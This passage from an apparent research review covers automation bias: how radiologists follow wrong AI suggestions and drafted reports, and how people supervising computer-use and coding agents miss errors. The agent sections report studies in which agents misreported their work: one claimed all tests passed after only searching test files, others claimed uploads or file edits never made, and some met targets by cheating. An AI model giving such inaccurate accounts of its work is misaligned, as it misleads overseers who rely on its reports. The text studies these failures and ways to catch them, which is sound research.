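On the 12 mammograms with wrong suggestions, an inexperienced radiologist chose the right category for two or three on average, and a very experienced one for five or six. Inexperienced radiologists were also the most likely to follow a suggestion that was too high.

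The researchers did not test the radiologists without AI, as the trade publication Diagnostic Imaging points out. The two columns cover different mammograms, so if the 12 were harder than the rest, the radiologists would have got some of them wrong anyway. In *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of how AI affects clinical reasoning, Sánchez (2026) adds that systems in clinical use make far fewer errors and that these readings had no consequences for patients. A lower error rate would mean fewer misled radiologists overall, but rare errors are also easier to miss, as described earlier.

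In a Milan study, six breast radiologists read 200 mammograms without AI, then with a real AI system, and then with the system and heatmaps showing which areas had influenced it. The researchers shifted 30% of the AI's recommendations by one category without telling the radiologists. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists*, the radiologists followed the altered recommendation in 36.1% of the cases where they saw it before making their own decision. The rate was 41.7% for the least experienced radiologists and 30.0% for the most experienced, but each group had only two people.

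The problem extends beyond breast imaging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes similar results in pathology and chest radiography, where clinicians followed wrong advice even after being told the system was unreliable. Some of the effect may be ordinary deference to advice. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert.

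### False marks on brain scans

In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms* (Kim, Schramm and colleagues, 2025), nine radiologists looked for aneurysms (bulges in an artery wall) in 20 brain scans, once with commercial AI software and once without. The two readings were at least four weeks apart. In half of the scans, the software had marked at least one harmless feature, such as a loop in a blood vessel, as an aneurysm.

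The three least experienced radiologists gave 30 ratings of these false marks. Without AI, they were certain in 19 of the 30 that there was no aneurysm. With AI, they were certain in only 7 and recommended a follow-up MRI scan 21 times instead of 9. The three most experienced radiologists were certain 19 times both with and without AI.

Many of the changed ratings expressed doubt rather than a wrong diagnosis. The software also helped the radiologists: their sensitivity rose from 88% to 97%, specificity stayed at 79%, and average reading time fell from 179 to 136 seconds. Two radiologists said they would feel obliged to follow up a marked finding for legal reasons, even if they doubted it.

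The study did not set out to include aneurysms the software had missed. Many of the radiologists assumed the manufacturer had tuned the software to miss very little, and showed little concern about missed aneurysms. If the software does miss one, that assumption gives them no reason to look for it.

### When the AI finds nothing

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of error in *Automation bias in action*. Ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms without AI. Six weeks later they read the same cases with a commercial system from Lunit, which marks suspicious areas and gives each a score. The team deliberately included 14 cancers that the AI had missed and 14 healthy women whose mammograms it had wrongly marked.

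| Cases | Recalled for more tests without AI | Recalled with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers that the AI missed | 71% | 39% |
| Healthy women whom the AI marked | 79% | 61% |

The figures are medians across the ten readers. The drop on the missed cancers is equivalent to finding between five and six of the 14 instead of ten. The readers became more accurate on the healthy women, although the AI was wrong about all of them.

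The readers therefore handled false alarms well and misses badly, but they recalled fewer women in both groups, and a general shift in that direction could produce both results. The AI session always came after the session without AI, so the readers' standards may have changed for other reasons. The AI's suspicion scores may also have reassured them. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a normal mammogram on which the AI made three marks with scores of only 10 to 35%. Six of the ten readers had wrongly marked something on it without AI, and two did with AI.

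Eye-tracking cameras showed that, on the cancers the AI had missed, readers fixed their gaze 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times without it. Taib and colleagues interpret this as reduced search effort, according to Hall (2026), in *Mammogram Interpretation and AI Automation Bias*. The difference of about 6% seems small beside the fall in sensitivity, so some readers may have looked at the cancer and dismissed it because the AI had not marked it.

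Directing radiologists' attention to marked areas also helps them find cancers. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), radiologists detected breast cancer more accurately with AI, and they spent more time looking at suspicious areas and less on the rest of the breast. The same habit can make them miss a cancer when the AI marks the wrong place or nothing at all.

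Taib and colleagues recommend that developers tune their systems to miss fewer cancers, since readers may dismiss the extra false alarms. But readings took longer when there were more marks, with a median of 25 seconds for no marks and 34 seconds for four or more. The recommendation also depends on the readers' experience. Taib's experienced readers dismissed many false marks, but the inexperienced radiologists in Kim's study often did not.

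The study was small and used one company's AI, and the readers had little experience working with such a system. The AI was wrong on 28 of the 60 cases, far more often than it would be in ordinary screening.

### Drafted reports

A draft report describes the whole image, including the parts it calls normal. Acosta, Dogra and colleagues (2024), in *The Impact of AI Assistance on Radiology Reporting*, tested how radiologists edit drafts that contain errors. One board-certified radiologist and two trainees each reported on 20 chest CT scans. They started from a simulated AI draft for half of the scans and from a standard template of normal findings for the rest. GPT-4 made the drafts by inserting the findings from the original report into the template. In half of the cases, it also introduced one to three errors, such as missed or invented findings.

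The median reporting time fell from 573 seconds with the template to 435 with the draft. An experienced radiologist reviewed the final reports and found about 8 clinically significant errors in the 30 that began as drafts (0.27 per report) and about 11 in the 29 that began as templates (0.38 per report). The difference was not statistically significant. By a rough calculation, the results are compatible with anything from about 70% fewer errors with the drafts to about 75% more. The study had only three readers, too few to show how radiologists in general would respond. Four of its seven authors work part-time for a radiology AI company.

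The comparison reveals little about reports that describe organs as normal by default, because the template already described every organ that way. A radiologist who overlooked a nodule would have signed a false normal sentence in either condition. The software also highlighted every abnormal finding in a draft, whether or not it was correct, so an invented finding stood out, while a missed one left an unhighlighted sentence from the template.

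Huang and colleagues measured time and quality in live use at Northwestern Medicine. They compared 11,980 X-ray studies that radiologists reported using AI drafts with 11,980 that the same radiologists had reported earlier without them. The average time per study fell from 189 to 160 seconds, or 15.5%. Radiologists who did not use the drafts showed no similar change over the period. Those who used the drafts changed, added or deleted words amounting to 31% of the draft's length for a typical chest X-ray and 63% for other X-rays.

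Colleagues who did not know which reports had begun as drafts reviewed 400 of each kind and found no difference in clinical accuracy or in the rate of omissions. Radiologists later issued corrections to 17 of the reports written with drafts and 16 of the others. This is the best evidence here that drafts can save time without lowering ordinary quality, but it is weaker evidence about rare misses. Only about one study in 3,000 had an unexpected, urgent pneumothorax, so a sample of 400 would most likely contain none. Corrections count only errors that somebody noticed, and the study did not assign drafts at random.

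Drafts can also make readers more alike. MedImaging, a trade publication, describes a test in which five radiologists read chest X-rays with and without AI-generated reports. Their sensitivity for abnormalities ranged from 54.2 to 80.7% without the reports and from 71.1 to 80.8% with them, so the least sensitive reader gained at least 16.9 percentage points. But their specificity ranged from 84.9 to 93.4% without the reports and from 85.2 to 87.3% with them, so at least one radiologist raised more false alarms with the drafts. Readers would show this pattern if they moved towards the draft's judgment whether or not it was better than their own.

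Drafts do not always save time. *Effectiveness, Safety, and Workflow Burden of Large Language Model–Based Medical Report Generation* (Huang, Zhu and Ni, 2026) reviewed 101 studies and rated the certainty of the evidence on time, safety and acceptance as very low. In one study, AI drafts of a report's closing summary took 18.3 seconds to edit, compared with 12.2 seconds for the radiologist baseline.

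### What it means to accept a draft

Many studies ask radiologists whether they would accept a report. Hong, Ham and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnostic Accuracy and Clinical Value of a Domain-specific Multimodal Generative AI Model*, had four radiologists each judge reports from three sources on the same 2,145 chest X-rays. They would have signed, without changes, 70.5% of the reports by a specialized model, 73.3% of those by radiologists and 29.6% of those by GPT-4Vision, an older general-purpose model.

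The radiologists would have changed more than a quarter of their colleagues' reports, so acceptance probably depends partly on style. Acceptance rates also don't measure how many of the accepted reports were wrong, because a radiologist who overlooks a small pneumothorax will accept a draft that overlooks it too.

Radiologists can come to accept more AI drafts with practice. In a study of 756 chest X-rays, five radiologists approved 54.6% of a model's drafts without changes at first and 60.2% by the end, according to Radiology Business' *Radiologists see significant reduction in reading times with AI-generated reports*. Their reading time fell from 25.8 to 19.3 seconds. They approved 68.9% of the drafts for normal X-rays and 52.6% of those for abnormal ones.

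The radiologists may have learned which drafts they could trust, or they may have started to check less. Telling these apart would require knowing how many of the approved drafts were wrong at the start and at the end. The researchers caution that the radiologists' growing comfort with unedited drafts did not necessarily affect the accuracy of the final reports. They call for studies of whether long exposure changes what radiologists will accept.

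### Readers who distrust the AI

Some readers correct the AI more readily than they correct a person. In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort*, Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues (2026) studied double reading, in which a second radiologist reviews each mammogram after a first reader. Four second readers reviewed mammograms from 220 women, 85 of whom had cancer. The researchers randomly assigned the first reader to be an AI system or one of five radiologists, and randomly chose whether to tell the second reader which it was. The first reader's marks looked the same in all cases.

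When the first reading was wrong, second readers had about twice the odds of reaching the right decision if that reading came from the AI rather than a human. They also corrected more errors when they knew who the first reader was. This is the opposite of what automation bias would predict, but it came mainly from false alarms. Across AI and human first readers, second readers dismissed 193 of 394 false alarms (49%) but found only 20 of 52 missed cancers (38%).

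Distrust of the AI also led to errors. In 13 readings, a second reader dismissed a cancer that the AI had correctly marked, while no second reader dismissed a cancer that a human had marked. Final accuracy was lower when the AI read first (80.8% against 85.0%), mostly because the AI raised more false alarms than the radiologists did.

Radiologists in live screening showed a similar distrust. In a Swedish trial of about 55,000 women, an AI system worked as an independent third reader alongside two radiologists. DOTmed, a trade publication, reported that clinicians recalled 4.6% of the women flagged only by the AI and 14.2% of those flagged only by a radiologist, although the women flagged only by the AI were more often found to have cancer.

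What readers know about a system may explain some of the difference between these results and the earlier ones. Dratsch's and Kim's teams began by showing readers correct AI suggestions, while Sossavi's team gave second readers the AI's accuracy figures and a page on its common failures. But information alone may not be enough to protect them. In a trial Sánchez describes, all 44 physicians had completed a 20-hour course on AI, but those who received advice with planted errors reasoned less accurately than those who received unaltered advice. The trial had no untrained group, so it doesn't show whether the course reduced the effect.

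AI can improve overall results even if its errors mislead readers. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 Swedish women to AI-supported screening or standard double reading. According to Sánchez, sensitivity was 80.5% with AI and 73.8% without, specificity was 98.5% in both groups, and reading workload was 44% lower with AI.

A calculation shows how this fits with the findings of Taib and colleagues. Suppose an AI misses 10% of cancers, and readers' sensitivity on those falls by 32 percentage points. Their overall sensitivity then falls by 3.2 points, which the AI would offset if it raised their sensitivity on the other 90% of cancers by about 3.6 points. If the AI missed 30% of cancers, the gain on the rest would have to be about 14 points. Average sensitivity can therefore stay the same or rise even though the AI makes a miss more likely for some patients.

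### Reading the image before the AI's answer

One proposed safeguard is for radiologists to form their own opinion before they see the AI's. The Milan study tested this by showing some of the altered recommendations only after the radiologists had made an initial reading. In this small study, reading first barely helped. The radiologists changed a correct reading to match the wrong recommendation in 61 of 180 cases (33.9%), compared with 65 of 180 (36.1%) when they saw the recommendation first.

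Seeing the AI's answer after their own reading can also make readers more confident without making them look again. In *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on BI-RADS Classification and Diagnostic Confidence*, trainee radiologists reassessed mammograms after seeing the AI's output. When they changed their confidence but not their rating, the main reason was that they trusted the AI more than their own first judgment.

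The Milan researchers still recommend reading the image without AI first and recording that reading. A hospital could then see where the reading and the AI disagree and send those cases to another radiologist. For drafts, however, a full reading beforehand would use up much of the time that the draft saves. A quicker option, which none of these studies tested, would have the radiologist record only a few critical findings, such as pneumothorax, before the draft appears.

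### Linking each sentence to the image

Linking each sentence to a region of the image would let a reviewer check a claim quickly. The closest evidence here is from the Milan heatmaps, which roughly halved the share of wrong AI recommendations that radiologists followed. That share fell from 36.1% to 17.8% when they saw the AI's answer first and from 33.9% to 17.2% when they saw it afterwards.

The heatmaps may help less in practice. The session with heatmaps always came last, after the radiologists had read the same images twice. The researchers had also altered the recommendations by hand, so if the heatmaps came from the unaltered model, some would have conflicted with the wrong recommendation and revealed the error. A heatmap for a genuine AI error would usually agree with it. Sánchez warns that explanations added after a prediction can increase trust without helping clinicians tell right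 answers from wrong ones.

Links also help less with errors that match expectations. If a draft invents a nodule, the link takes the radiologist to a spot with no nodule. But "no pneumothorax" refers to the edges of both lungs, so the radiologist still has to search all of the linked region, and an omitted finding has no sentence to link.

### Planting known errors

Hall reports that the radiologist Paola Clauser, in an editorial on the study by Taib and colleagues, recommends that each hospital regularly test its AI on local cases, because software updates can change its performance. Like the usual tests, these would show which errors the AI makes, but not which ones radiologists fail to catch. The audit described earlier would test the reviewers by slipping known errors into some drafts.

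To estimate a catch rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points, a hospital would need to plant about 100 errors, which means 10,000 drafts at one error per 100. It would also need to count omissions and invented findings separately, since Taib's readers handled the AI's misses and false alarms so differently.

Planting more errors would give an answer sooner, but reviewers might be more alert than usual because errors would be more common. The measured catch rate would then be higher than in ordinary work, although the extra alertness could be useful in itself. The software would also have to remove any planted error the radiologist missed before the report reached the patient's doctor. The experiments in this section planted errors to study automation bias, and none tested whether planting them routinely makes radiologists better at catching real ones.

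## What users notice when they supervise agents

A radiologist who doubts a draft report can look at the scan, which is usually open on the same screen. Someone who has asked a computer-use agent to save a document mostly has the agent's account of what it did, and has to look elsewhere to check it.

### What the user sees

Magentic-UI, a research agent from Microsoft that operates a web browser, has a typical interface. While the agent works, one panel shows a running commentary, with the plan, a line for each action and short summaries of groups of actions. Another panel shows the live browser and keeps screenshots. When the agent finishes, it adds a summary headed "Final Answer".

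Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, watched 12 employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI for three tasks at once. Most participants found the commentary and screenshots long and repetitive, and eight wanted to do other work while the agent ran. Four focused on the final result instead of the record of the run, and another four looked further only if something in the result seemed unlikely.

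Software developers supervise their agents in a similar way. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) reports interviews from mid-2025 with 17 experienced developers, 12 of them from the researchers' own company. The developers rarely watched an agent work and relied mostly on reviewing its output afterwards. Several treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done. Others were much stricter, and one read and approved every line of code that would go into a larger system.

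### Why the final summary is the weakest part of the record

The summary is the part of the record most likely to describe what the agent expected instead of what happened. A screenshot shows the screen at some moment, and a log entry corresponds to a command the agent issued. But the agent writes the summary from whatever remains in its context, and as described earlier, its own sentences often remain there after the screenshots are gone.

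*Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich, 2026) compared coding agents' final messages with logs of their actions in 5,851 real sessions. A typical session had 59 actions and a final message with four claims. On average, the messages referred to about 9% of the actions. Any readable summary has to leave out most of the log, so claims that the log does not support are the more serious problem. One agent reported that all tests had passed when it had only searched through the test files. Another reported sending its changes to a shared server, but its log contained no command to do so.

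The study gives no reliable rate of unsupported claims. A language model matched claims to log entries and found no support for 35% of them, but it agreed with human coders only slightly more often than chance. Its errors usually favored the agent, so the true share may be higher than 35%.

Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich also tested whether agents tend to report their plans instead of their actions. The further a run departed from the agent's stated plan, the more the final message resembled the plan rather than the action log (a correlation of 0.55). Part of this correlation follows from how the measures are defined. If an agent carries out every planned step in order, the log contains the whole plan, so the message cannot match the plan better than it matches the log. The comparison also used only six broad types of action, such as reading and writing, so the result is weak evidence that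 agents describe what they expected to do.

### Finding the error in a finished run

In the Magentic-UI sessions, participants missed small errors that changed the result. One participant, who was ordering food, read in the agent's log that three items had been added to the cart and believed it, but the cart in the browser contained only two. In another task, the agent had to calculate how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes, and ten of the 12 completed attempts were wrong. Six times the agent could not find the youth price and estimated it. Only three of those six participants noticed, and none of the three got the correct answer.

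Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues then designed three shorter displays and asked 12 people to judge finished runs. The displays were a flowchart of the agent's steps, a text with clickable citations, and a checklist of the task's requirements with a list of the agent's assumptions. Participants recognized 39% of the wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the citations and 65% with the checklist. Each display had its own tasks and only two wrong answers, so differences between the tasks may explain part of the gap. The checklist was also the slowest, at about nine minutes per wrong answer.

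People who accepted a wrong answer often explained that the agent's steps looked reasonable. A flowchart makes this mistake more likely because it shows the steps a sensible person would take, whether or not each one worked.

In the final experiment, the team linked the checklist to the full record of the run and compared this display with the ordinary one. Twelve new participants each judged eight runs, half of which had wrong answers. They were right 73% of the time with the ordinary display and 77% with the linked checklist, a difference of two judgments out of 48. Judging from the published averages, participants accepted 11 of the 24 wrong answers with either display, so they improved only by rejecting fewer correct answers.

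With the new display, participants who missed an error were also more confident that the answer was right (4.8 out of 7, up from 3.6). The researchers had filled in the checklist by hand from the agent's record, so if the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the checklist showed a green tick. Such a tick only repeats the agent's claim, but a reviewer can easily mistake it for independent confirmation.

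### Checks that cannot reveal the error

People do not always know when they have stopped checking properly. *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Some had skipped checks deliberately, and one called this a problem of discipline rather than awareness. Others noticed the lapse only afterward, for example after an AI had cited an article that did not exist.

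In one study, 36 people each completed six short Python tasks with a coding agent. In a third of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the built-in checks did not catch. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 cases. In the other 43 cases, 79% of their confidence ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5.

In 65 of the 71 cases, participants did at least one check beyond the compulsory one, but they produced evidence that could reveal the defect in only 35, and they misread it in five of those. For example, one program was supposed to add up a customer's charges but ignored refunds. Rerunning an example without a refund gives the same result whether or not the defect is there, so that result has a likelihood ratio of 1. Entering a charge and an equal refund reveals the defect, because the balance should be zero but isn't.

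A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps only briefly. Participants fixed 12 of 24 hidden defects when the built-in checks had failed on the task just before. When one correct task came in between, they fixed only 1 of 11. The second figure comes from only six people, but it fits the earlier argument that a run of correct outputs makes reviewers less careful.

Feedback may have helped more. After three tasks, participants learned which of their solutions had failed, and the share of hidden defects they fixed rose from 28% in the first half to 51% in the second. They checked about as often as before, but more of their checks could reveal the defect. Practice may account for part of the rise. Frequent use of agents made no measurable difference, but programming skill did. Self-described beginners fixed 17% of the hidden defects, and advanced programmers fixed 57%.

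### Failures that people expect to notice

In *Babysitting AI Agents*, Mittal, Neville and colleagues (2026) sorted complaints from 163,487 Reddit posts into 23 types of failure. Of these complaints, 10.3% were about agents falsely reporting their actions. One user later found that an agent had not properly updated one of 15 files, although it had reported doing so.

The team then asked 73 experienced users to read descriptions of such failures and rate how serious each was and how easy it would be to notice. Users who thought a failure plausible but had never encountered it rated it about half a point less noticeable, on a five-point scale, than users who had encountered it. The types that users rated as more serious also tended to be rated as harder to notice (the correlation between seriousness and ease of noticing was −0.61).

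These ratings are opinions about described cases and do not measure detection. The comparison is also biased, because users who never discover a false report will say they have not met one. The same bias affects estimates of how common each failure is. Of the 17 people asked about agents that agree too readily, which is visible in the conversation, 15 said they had experienced it. Only 4 of 17 said they had experienced an agent that met a target by cheating, which is much easier to overlook.

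### Watching the agent work

In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested 22 people on websites designed to manipulate visitors, for example with a consent box already ticked. Each person did eight tasks alone and supervised recorded runs of OpenAI's Operator agent on eight others. A split screen showed the agent's plan in text beside its actions.

Participants focused on what the agent was doing, and several looked only at the product it had selected or only at the browser tab it had opened. Eight described switching between the two panels, and they often missed actions while doing so. Participants reported noticing no manipulation in 66% of the tasks they supervised, compared with 59% of those they did alone. This difference is small, and participants watched recordings and could not take over from the agent.

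Supervision still protected participants from much of the manipulation. The paper's results table shows that they avoided it more often when supervising in 10 of the 16 tasks, equally often in four and less often in two. This was partly because they stopped the run when the agent did something unexpected, such as accepting terms without scrolling through them. A click that narrowly misses the Save button would look normal, so they would have no reason to stop the run.

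Participants almost always examined an action, such as placing an order, when the agent asked them to approve it. These requests help direct attention to important steps. But users approve an action before it happens, so their approval cannot show whether it worked.

### How this differs from reading a scan

An agent's user often has neither the evidence nor a radiologist's years of training in how to search it. Participants in the Magentic-UI sessions had no common routine, and how closely they supervised the agent ranged from cursory to thorough. An agent's error may also stay hidden for longer, because nobody may need a missing file for days or weeks.

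However, the user can often settle the question for certain. Anyone with access to a folder can check whether a file is there, whereas a finding on an X-ray may stay in doubt until a CT scan.

This makes checking quick when the user knows what to check. Suppose the user would lose an hour of work if a failure to save went unnoticed, and opening the folder takes ten seconds. By the earlier rule, the check is worthwhile if the chance of failure is above 10/3,600, or about 0.3%. But the folder may contain an older version of the document, and then the user would have to open the file or look at when it was last changed to notice the failure. Users also can't check some results, such as whether a message arrived in someone else's inbox.

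### Showing the evidence beside the result

In *HANSEL*, Zhang, Hwang and Nam (2026) examined 96 runs by web agents and judged that only 25% of the steps mattered for checking the answer. Their system, also called HANSEL, uses a language model to select the relevant web pages and opens them live beside the answer, with the agent's searches and filters restored and the important parts highlighted. In one example, the user could see that the agent had searched for apartments in Highland Park instead of Detroit and correct the location on the same page.

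Fourteen people each did four tasks with HANSEL and four others with an ordinary display that showed the agent's answer and links to its sources. Both displays included the full log. Half of the agent's answers were wrong, and participants had to submit the right answer. The table compares the results with those of the checklist experiment.

| | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues | Zhang and colleagues |
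|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers caught, ordinary display | 13 of 24 | 17 of 28 |
| Wrong answers caught, new display | 13 of 24 | 19 of 28 |
| Average time, ordinary display | 271 seconds | 168 seconds |
| Average time, new display | 230 seconds | 130 seconds |
| Average confidence, ordinary display | 4.2 out of 7 | 4.8 out of 7 |
| Average confidence, new display | 4.6 out of 7 | 6.1 out of 7 |

In the HANSEL study, an error counts as caught only if the participant also found the right answer. The checklist experiment's times cover only checks that found an error, while HANSEL's cover all correctly answered tasks. Both studies had so few participants that the measured gain in errors caught is indistinguishable from zero. The time saved was statistically significant only for HANSEL, at about 22%.

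A faster check is still valuable because people will check more often. Suppose again that an unnoticed error wastes an hour and that a check catches 61% of errors, as it did with the ordinary display. A 168-second check is worthwhile when the chance of an error is above 168/(3,600 × 0.61), or about 7.7%. For a 130-second check, the threshold falls to about 5.9%. But the rise in confidence could cancel this benefit if it leads people to check less.

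HANSEL can also mislead users, because it found 86% of the pages that the researchers considered relevant and so may leave out the one that contains the mistake. If it had no page at all to show for a claim, though, that would alert the user. In one run, for example, the agent named a bar near a museum from its general knowledge, without visiting a page that supported the answer. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich similarly propose marking any claimed outcome that no action in the log verified, but they did not test this.

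The studies also support some ways of checking an agent's work. Dissanayake's participants did better when they tested a specific requirement instead of rerunning a supplied example. After an agent made changes nobody requested, one of Mittal's participants now compares the old and new versions of files before accepting an agent's work, instead of relying on its summary.

HANSEL's tasks were mostly searches for information, so the experiment did not test evidence that a file was saved, such as a fresh listing of the folder shown beside the agent's claim. Mittal and colleagues suggest showing screenshots or short replays of the run. These would help users notice that an agent searched in the wrong place, but often not that a save failed.
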